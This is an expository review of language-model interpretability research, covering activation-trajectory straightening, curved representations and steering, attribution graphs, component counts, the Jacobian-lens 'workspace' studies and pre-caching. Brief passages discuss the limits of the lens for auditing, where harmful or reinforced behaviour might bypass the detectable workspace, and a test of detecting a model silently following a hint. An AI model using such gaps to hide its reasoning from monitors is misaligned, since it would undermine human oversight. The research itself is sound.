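An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 90 degrees means it turns at a right angle. A text's curvature at a given layer is the average angle over the text, and straightening is the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one.

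Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that predicting the next word encourages straight paths because they are easy to extend. If a path is straight and its steps are equal, the next point is xₖ + (xₖ − xₖ₋₁), a linear function of the last two points. They found that curvature falls from the first layers to the middle ones, and falls further in models that predict text better. Models also assigned higher probability to the words in sentences with straighter paths, and their own continuations were straighter than the real ones. Untrained models did not show these patterns.

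A path can become straighter and still be far from straight. If the vectors at successive words were unrelated points in a space with many dimensions, the average angle between consecutive steps would be about 120 degrees, not 90, because each step away from a point partly undoes the step that led to it. A fall from 120 to 100 degrees would count as straightening, but the path would still, on average, turn partly back on itself at each word.

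Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether paths in Gemma-2-27B also become straighter as the model learns from its prompt. On narrative passages, the model's middle layers straightened the path, and shuffling the words removed much of the effect. In another task, they assigned 36 ordinary words to the squares of a six-by-six grid and gave the model the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares. Each word therefore always appeared next to the same few words. After enough of the walk, the model gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares, and its path through new stretches of the walk became straighter. Across five context lengths, the average score for neighbours and the average straightening had a correlation of 0.99, though this is based on only five points.

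They then made the grid harder to detect. Each of 16 hidden squares could produce any of four words, and they withheld some pairs of words that came from neighbouring squares. The model still predicted those pairs, and the path through them still became straighter. Copying earlier word pairs can't explain this, so the straightening happened as the model learned which groups of words were connected.

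The pattern broke down when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers.

| Part of the prompt | Change in straightness with more context or examples |
|---|---|
| Walks on the visible or hidden grid | Increases |
| Country-and-capital questions: the country | Drops after the first example, then stays level |
| The same: the fixed text before each answer | Increases with each example |
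| The same: the capital | No clear change |
| Riddles: the question | No clear change |
| Riddles: the list of options | Increases |
| Riddles: the answer | Decreases |

Straightness increased when the model only had to continue a familiar format, but not when it had to supply the answer. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks. Linear extrapolation is therefore unlikely to explain how they predict in general. Even for the grids, the evidence is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the paths to test the effect.

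In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They compared the curvature of the activations' path over the last few words with the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in uncertainty. Then they changed the activations at a middle layer by adding small random vectors, 300 for each token. When the vectors lay along the path's recent directions, changes that increased the curvature also tended to increase the entropy. They found no reliable link for vectors in random directions or in the directions along which activations vary most overall.

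This is better evidence that the shape of the path matters, but a push along the path's recent directions may also alter what the activations represent about the last few words. The change in entropy could come from that rather than from the bend. King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on curvature. The straighter paths lowered entropy slightly, meaning the models were more confident, but they predicted about as well as before.

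In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) argues that models do not extrapolate at all. At the middle layer of a small GPT-2, Barenholtz fitted a line through the vectors of three successive words and measured how well its direction matched later steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.44 for the next step and 0.10 for the one after, compared with 0.03 for two random directions. Barenholtz infers that the direction fades within a word and that the model computes each position afresh from the full context.

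The measure ignores whether a step goes forwards or backwards, so even the 0.44 is doubtful evidence of momentum. Three unrelated points followed by a fourth would score about 0.5, for the same reason that their average angle is 120 degrees. But at the last layer the score was 0.61 and stayed at 0.54 for the next three steps, so this argument applies only to the middle layer. The steady score there could mean that the path keeps going the same way or that it moves back and forth along the same line.

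### How a model decides when to break a line

The clearest case of a model computing with curves comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or printed court rulings. Suppose earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight remain, so the model should predict a line break. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out all of these numbers itself.

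The model first counts the characters in the current line. The embeddings already contain information about each token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer then roughly estimate the count. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention more widely, which indicates how many tokens have passed. The head in effect multiplies this number by an average token length of about four characters and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Together, five such heads estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

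Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This is possible because a linear coordinate can track position along a curve, just as height shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

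The curve bends through a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their vectors stay similar in length. On a single line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need some very long vectors, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would take up too much space.

It also makes comparison easy. The model counts the width of earlier lines in a similar way and stores it at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads then compare this width with the current count. As a simplified example, suppose the count i sits on a circle at the angle iα and the width k at the angle kα, where α is small enough that the numbers don't wrap round. The product of the two vectors is proportional to cos((k − i)α), which is largest when the line is exactly full. If a head first rotates the counts by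 5α, the product becomes

cos((k − i − 5)α)

and is largest when five characters remain. Softmax then turns the high score into strong attention to the line break. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with either number instead of peaking near the end of the line.

A single attention head doesn't track the number of characters left on the line precisely enough. One head's output, for example, is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads use different rotations, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes counts across the whole range. In the late layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Given one position followed by a line break and one that wasn't, such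 a boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting its six dimensions seriously harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count of 42 with other counts, within those six dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

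The rotations, the sums and the final boundary are linear, but the attention weights that connect them are not. The mechanism is also evidence against the strong word-statistics account, because the number of characters since the last line break is not an association between recent words. But this number is a running total, computed partly by a rule of thumb, so it is weak evidence that the model represents what a text describes.

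### Steering in a straight line or along a curve

If a model stores a quantity along a curve, adding a fixed vector should eventually push the activations off it. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, which made its "belief" about the source easy to measure. As the distribution's mean went from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average activations traced a curve.

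The researchers then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and for 300. This shifted the mean as intended but also made the distribution much wider. Moving the activations along the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation far closer to 100. The model also produced a wide distribution for about 300 tokens when the numbers really did switch from one mean to the other. But the researchers were aiming for a narrower distribution, so the widening was a side effect of moving the activations in a straight line.

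Linear probes had not revealed this. They identified the mean with an accuracy of 87% to 99%, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the comparison to words. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and moved its activations from those for one answer to those for another. Probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the outputs on average 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without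 steering.

For a circle, like the one the months form, simple geometry explains the jump. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle of radius r, separated by an angle φ, lies at a distance of

r · cos(φ/2)

from the centre. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a circle apart, or about 154 degrees, so the midpoint keeps only 22% of the radius. It is in the middle of the circle, not especially close to any day.

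The comparison gives the curve one advantage, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew it through the average activations for each answer. A path along it from Monday to Thursday was therefore bound to pass through activations that normally produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Their reverse experiment avoids this problem. Without using the curve, they searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

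Most concepts that people want to steer lack the obvious order that weekdays and numbers have. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of bending varies by concept, and that a curved method helps most where the bending is strong. Some of the harm from straight steering may also come from changing the length of the activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found in seven models that information about a concept is mainly in the direction of the activations, but that their length can determine whether the text remains usable under strong steering.

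### Which claims compete

Directions, curves and input-dependent maps describe a model at different levels. A direction lets researchers read or change one quantity. A curve shows how activations are arranged across many inputs, and a map like Golden's describes what the network did with a single input. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a probe can read the character count along a direction, and attention heads rotate the curve that represents the count. If Claude works like the models Golden tested, it would also have an exact linear map for any given text.

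Claims at the same level can conflict. A model can't store a quantity along both a single straight line and a strongly bent curve, and the two predict different results from steering. The evidence favors the curve for character counts, weekdays and the means of number lists. A straight direction may be a good enough approximation where the curve bends only slightly or the edit is small. The claim that a fixed linear map could replace a whole stack of layers conflicts with the failed replacements in Mistral 7B. Golden's successful maps don't support that claim, because they change with every text.

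The claim that models predict by extending a straight path conflicts with Barenholtz's view that they recompute each position from the full context. Results from few-shot prompts rule out extrapolation as the only method, but it is still unclear whether models use it in continuous text. A decisive experiment would have to bend the path without changing what the activations represent about the context, and Hosseini and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to edit activations while keeping them within their natural range.

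None of these claims clearly supports one side of the dispute between word statistics and structured representations. Word-pair counts can produce a circle of months, so a curve is not in itself evidence of a richer representation. A model can also represent a situation in detail along straight directions, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

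## How much of a model's activity serves the next token

To find out how much of a network's work goes into choosing the next token, researchers have traced individual predictions back through the network, counted the parts each one depends on, and removed the rest. Probes and geometric measurements can't show this, because a probe only finds a quantity in the model's activations and a geometric measurement only describes the curve it lies on.

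### Tracing a single answer

A single feed-forward unit often responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of which units influence which would be unreadable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by training a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, is rarely active, and people can often label a feature from the texts that activate it. As Golden's method does, the researchers froze the attention weights and normalisation factors for each prompt, so every connection between features is linear and has a definite strength. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, runs from the words of the prompt through the active features to the scores of candidate next words. Error nodes represent whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

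Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and together these raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", as expected from plain association. To check the route through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

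The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model had worked out an intermediate step and used it. But Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they show that such steps occur but not how common they are.

### Counting the components behind a prediction

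An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, instead counted the parts of the original network that a prediction depends on. A component here is either one feed-forward unit or one channel of an attention head. Each component adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the text. Apart from a share that comes directly from the embeddings, the score of token t is therefore a sum with one term per component:

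κᵤ = aᵤ · (cᵤ · dₜ)

Here aᵤ is the activity of component u, cᵤ is the vector it writes, and dₜ is the direction from which the model reads the score of token t. Oskin's main model has the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward units and 768 attention channels, for a total of 46,080 components.

Some of the terms are negative, and the count depends on how one treats them. Suppose two components add 6 and 3 to a word's score, fifty others add 0.4 each, and another fifty subtract 0.38 each. The net score is 10, and the two largest components account for 9 of it, or 90%. The usual method ignores the signs, so the contributions add up to 48, and it takes 90 components to reach 90% of that total.

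The gap is much larger in real models. When Oskin ignored whether contributions were positive or negative, a single prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 components, depending on the model. A net count for the main model found 53 components. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net score, and twenty times in the main model.

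Oskin argues that the opposing contributions are a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping it organised, so they shouldn't count as part of the answer. But contributions that cancel out can still be necessary. In the example above, deleting the fifty small positive contributions would lower the score from 10 to −10. The figure of 53 therefore holds only if everything else still cancels.

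Deletion tests depend less on the counting rule because they measure the effect on the prediction itself. In the main model, removing 13 components changed the predicted token, while removing 13 random ones did not. Oskin also set all but eight components to zero at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never preserved the token in 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, keeping between two and sixteen components was enough, and the largest models were among those that needed the fewest.

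More than eight components contribute to the prediction, though. The rest of the network still runs in full at every earlier position, and any surviving attention channels can collect the results. When Oskin traced predictions all the way back, they drew on 1% to 3% of the model, which would be about 460 to 1,380 components in a network the size of the main one.

The other components are also active. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives, whatever the model is about to predict. Oskin regards this as upkeep and concludes that these components aren't saving work for later tokens either. The evidence is that keeping only the small set did a quarter as much damage to the current prediction as keeping only an equally large random set, but the two edits did equal damage to the prediction of each of the next 512 tokens.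 The small set therefore has no special role in later predictions. The comparison doesn't by itself show that the other components have no role in them, because both edits remove nearly all of those components.

A small count is compatible with either account of language models. A few units could be enough to predict "York" after "New", or to read out a conclusion the network had reached from a whole page. What activates the units is more informative. Only a little over a quarter of what drives a feed-forward unit corresponds to a category of tokens that the embeddings already group together. The rest matches no such category, but it separated into grammatical categories when Oskin sorted it by the earlier components that supplied it. So the units respond largely to things the network has computed, which predicting from a table of word pairs would not require. But grammatical categories fall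 far short of representing a situation.

### Words a model might say later

Another approach is to work out which words a model's activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry here tells how much one number in a final-layer vector changes in response to a tiny change in one number of a middle-layer vector. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

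J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

The average covers every position in 1,000 texts and includes each position's effect on later positions as well as on its own output. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by J and then applying the model's unembedding gives a ranked list of the words that the vector would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to middle layers, without J. The J-lens finds intelligible words in earlier layers than the logit lens does. Neel Nanda, who worked on the ownership probes for Othello and now leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026), he points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. A version limited to the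 next token does only slightly better than the logit lens. Much of what the J-lens detects is therefore information that the model may need later.

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. At a typical position in the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all positively weighted sums of a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

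In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From there until the last few layers, it often shows words that are neither in the text nor about to appear, and the same words tend to persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it shows the next token. For example, the researchers asked the model to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while computing 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in progressively later layers, and finally "edly", the rest of the word.

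Some of this content clearly prepares for a later reply. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and added that the pain was gone. While the model was still processing that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". At 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". The base model, which had only been pretrained, showed "pain" and "feels" in both cases. The base model has a J-space too, so next-token training is enough to produce one, but training as an assistant changed its contents. The researchers suggest that a chatbot no longer has to predict the user's words and can use those positions to prepare its own.

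### Swapping an intermediate step

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the strengths of two J-lens directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After they swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant", it answered "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

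Swapping the intermediate words typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the "spider" swap doesn't change the answer directly. If it worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, swapping the answers should work at the same layers.

The researchers also found directions for the intermediate steps without using the lens. They averaged the activations over different prompts that implied the same thing, such as China, and split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping this part alone gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the outside part alone. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the outside part from changing the relevant J-space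 content in later layers.

A single swap between France and China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. Across all 192 cases, which also included months and animals, 40% of swaps worked. The number swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that the lens misses.

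The strong word-statistics account has trouble explaining these results, because the prompt stays the same while the answer changes to fit a word that isn't in it. The evidence for a structured representation is more limited, because a model could answer the spider question by chaining two associations, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens shows an unordered collection of concepts. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model connects them.

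### What survives without the J-space

A model relies on the J-space for some uses of a piece of information but not for others. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Similarly, the character count that a model uses to break lines did not appear in the J-space until the model was asked a question that required it.

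The researchers then removed J-space content more broadly. They deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared the directions for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete its answer. The table gives the results for Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

| Task | Effect of removing J-space content |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar | Scores stay at or near normal, even with the strongest version of the edit |
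| Two-step factual questions | Accuracy falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero with the strongest version |
| Trivia, analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets | Scores fall well below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| School maths problems, answered directly | Scores fall much more than when the model writes out its steps |
| School maths problems, with written steps | Scores hold up considerably better |

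Written steps may store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space, which would explain the difference between the two maths rows. On ordinary text, the edit changed the next-token prediction much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. Where the prediction changed, the model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation. In one passage, for example, the model no longer used the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

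In another experiment, the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads best at passing J-space content from one position to another. In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 top-ranked words in the J-space at each position remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after disabling random heads. But the model's top choice for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of the J-space's content at a given position therefore has little effect on the next token.

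These results give some support to the weak version of the word-statistics account, since a model can predict most ordinary tokens without the kind of content the lens detects. But the remaining processing isn't necessarily n-gram statistics. A model has to use information from well before the last few words to keep writing in Spanish or break a line at the right column.

The researchers describe the tasks that need the J-space as flexible and the others as automatic. This distinction is partly circular, because they also propose defining "automatic" for language models as not depending on the J-space. They have no way to predict which kind a new task will be. Few people would guess, for example, that answering trivia questions depends on the J-space while answering multiple-choice knowledge questions doesn't, as the table shows.

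### Reviews and replications

Nanda considers the study strong evidence that models have a working memory, in which they store intermediate results for many parts of the network to use. He thinks the J-lens gives only a rough picture of it, because the model's concepts are unlikely to match the tokens in its vocabulary one for one and averaging over many texts adds noise. He expects the lens to fail to detect some concepts and to show others that aren't there. These errors do more harm in interventions than in reading, because a swap also moves the activations along the mistaken part of a direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues list similar limitations. They couldn't make sense of some readouts, and they can't tell whether the early layers have no such content or the lens fails to detect it.

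Nanda also examined a simpler explanation for the two-step answers. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" to reach Paris, without ever identifying France as a separate step. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well in the middle layers. In the Claude models, swapping the country worked much better there. But when Nanda and his team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined, so the simpler explanation may be right for some questions.

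He finds multi-step arithmetic more convincing. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Changing each number worked at about the same depth, even when the researchers used average activations instead of the lens.

Others have applied the lens to smaller open models. *JLence*, one developer's reimplementation, runs on a laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A reader who commented on Nanda's review tested whether a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only word frequencies in the text scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required in advance. As with probes, an accurate readout is weak evidence unless it clearly beats what can be predicted from the wording alone.

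The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of a piece of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, and their colleagues call the discovery of the J-space a landmark but emphasise some differences from the brain's workspace. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity that a transformer mostly lacks, and the theory predicts dedicated neurons for it, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else. Human working memory is also usually thought to hold three or four items, not 25. However, many of the 25 active words are variants of one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated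 words, only about six of the listed words were present at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The same collection includes a commentary by Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the swaps and deletions are equally good evidence about prediction whether or not it does.

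### A narrow region near the prediction

The J-lens starts from every word a model might say. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the one token it does predict. The study divides each residual-stream vector h into four parts at right angles to one another:

h = P + D + S + F

P is the part that lies along the predicted token's unembedding direction. Guda removes P, then finds the few directions along which the remaining vectors vary most across prompts. D is the part along these directions, and S is the part along the next few. F is everything left over, and it covers thousands of dimensions.

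In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, P, D and S together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that called for a one-word answer. This total stayed about the same in wider models, while F grew. The total is small partly because the method limits D and S to 12 directions each, but the limit isn't the full explanation, since D's effective size was in single digits.

Guda then rotated the activations within each part while the models generated text. Disturbing D changed the output immediately and often made the model switch to a different kind of task. Disturbing S changed the text only several tokens later, and the model kept to the original task. Disturbing F was also harmful, although each of its directions alone has little effect on the next token's score. Guda concludes that the model expresses its choice in the narrow region near the prediction, and that much of the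 computation behind the choice happens in F.

The label "near the prediction" may be misleading, because D and S contain the directions in which prompts differ most after P is removed, and prompts can differ in many ways besides the next word. The interventions are better evidence than the label, and they suggest that a model keeps some information for the current token separate from information it needs a little later. Like Oskin's deletions, they also show that a part of the network can contribute little directly to a token's score and still be necessary for producing it.

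### When a state becomes specific to its outcome

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) examined how early in the layers the outcome takes shape. They ran 1,024 texts through each of six models and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They called the final vector for each text its endpoint. At each layer, they counted the text's "competitors", the other 1,023 texts' endpoints that were closer to its current vector than its own endpoint was.

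From the first layer on, a vector was closer to its own endpoint than to the average of the other endpoints. This doesn't establish an early prediction, because many individual endpoints were still closer. Measured by ordinary distance, five of the six models had hundreds of closer endpoints through much of their depth. Part of the early preference comes from the input token, whose embedding stays in the residual stream. Among texts that ended in the same token, the preference was weaker but didn't disappear.

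The number of competitors can fall abruptly even if the vector turns gradually. Suppose the endpoints point in random directions in a space of D dimensions, and a is the cosine of the angle between the current vector and its own endpoint. With M alternatives, the expected number of competitors is roughly

M · [1 − Φ(a√D)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take 1,023 alternatives and 4,096 dimensions. When a is 0.01, one would expect about 267 competitors. When a is 0.05, one would expect fewer than one, although the vector has turned by only a little over two degrees. A sudden drop in competitors is therefore not evidence of a sudden decision.

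The competitors also change from layer to layer, and new ones appear even while the total is falling. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that no new competitors can appear if a vector moves straight towards its own endpoint, because any alternative that is farther away than that endpoint stays farther away. So the layers don't simply eliminate candidates one after another. But an endpoint is a whole vector, and texts with the same predicted token can have different endpoints. The number of competitors therefore measures how specific a vector has become to its text, and only indirectly how settled the next token is.

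An experiment in the workspace study gives more direct evidence of a choice between two interpretations. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", the researchers replaced the embedding of the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at a certain proportion. The researchers measured the position of the activations themselves, so the sharpness isn't a side effect of counting competitors. The activations settle on one reading of the input in the same layers where the J-space becomes readable, well before the last layers, where activity shifts toward the next token.

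### The limits of a full explanation

Nanda points out that the J-lens identifies the variables a model uses but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to go further by drawing an attribution graph for the same arithmetic problem in Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens directions in place of transcoder features. The graph has nodes for 21, 42, 49 and "doubled", and the "doubled" node feeds into the 42 node. When they swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model's answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

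However, the graph doesn't show how the model got 21. Swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the output also passes through nodes that represent unnamed remainders, so even for a short sum, the graph leaves out most of the computation.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space. They consider the J-lens a useful but incomplete tool for auditing models. A harmful behaviour that training has strongly reinforced might become automatic and bypass the J-space, and a plan might not show up clearly if no single token names its main concept.

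## Whether models prepare words beyond the next one

Much of the information the J-lens detects may matter only for later tokens, and it could be there for several reasons. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or its processing of earlier tokens could have helped it find the rhyme.

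Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that computation at one token can help predict later ones. "Breadcrumbs" are features that a model computes to predict the next token and that also turn out to help with later tokens. At the line break, for example, a model might represent that the poem is about a hungry animal, which helps it predict "His hunger" and later "rabbit". "Pre-caching" means computing something that is useful only for later tokens. At the line break, listing words that rhyme with "grab it" would be pre-caching, because the list doesn't help predict "His".

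Planning differs from both. A model plans a word if it represents the word before it is due, and this representation influences both the word and those leading up to it. If a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", that is planning but not pre-caching, because the early representation of "accountant" helps to predict the next token. A model that stored a rhyme at the line break and ignored it until the end of the line would be pre-caching without planning.

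### Training that ignores later tokens

Training on one token at a time can still reward pre-caching, because later positions read earlier activations through attention. Let ℓᵢ be the loss at position i, and θᵢ the parameters as the model uses them at that position. (A transformer uses the same parameters everywhere, but one can still ask how a change at one position would affect each loss.) Training adjusts the computation at position i according to the gradient

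∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

The term with ℓᵢ improves the prediction at position i, and the other terms improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues devised "myopic" training, which removes those other terms. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but it was not trained to make them useful for later tokens, so any help they give comes from breadcrumbs.

The first test used an artificial task. At each step the model receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. The easy method is to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives, in case a later step needs it. A model that hasn't done this has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

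When the switch was on only 1% of the time, there was a 90% chance that no later step would need a given sine. Normally trained two-layer transformers computed it anyway, and a linear probe could read it from the activations after the first layer. The normally trained models had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can learn to pre-cache results that later steps will rarely use.

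On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions, and so amounted to a bigram model, had a loss of 5.33. Using context therefore reduced the myopic model's loss by about 94% as much as it reduced the normally trained model's.

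They also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens the normal model's current prediction. They trained a second network to use the normal model's earlier activations but optimize only the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the normal model's. A model of this size seems to rely mainly on breadcrumbs.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already been trained normally before the myopic training began, so the growing gap may partly reflect how well they adapted to the change. The short passages also left little room for long-range preparation.

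### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Lookahead can be essential to a task and still be hard to learn from next-token training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task on which models fail to learn to predict the next token well. They distinguish this failure from a common objection to generating text token by token, which is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake. They reply that this objection concerns how a trained model generates text and assumes the model has already learned to predict the next token well.

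Suppose two paths lead out of node 5: 5→9→4→1 and 5→7→2→8. The model receives the individual links in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (1), and has to write 5, 9, 4, 1. The only hard step is choosing between 9 and 7. Working backwards from 1 makes this easy, because only 4 leads to 1, only 9 leads to 4, and only 5 leads to 9.

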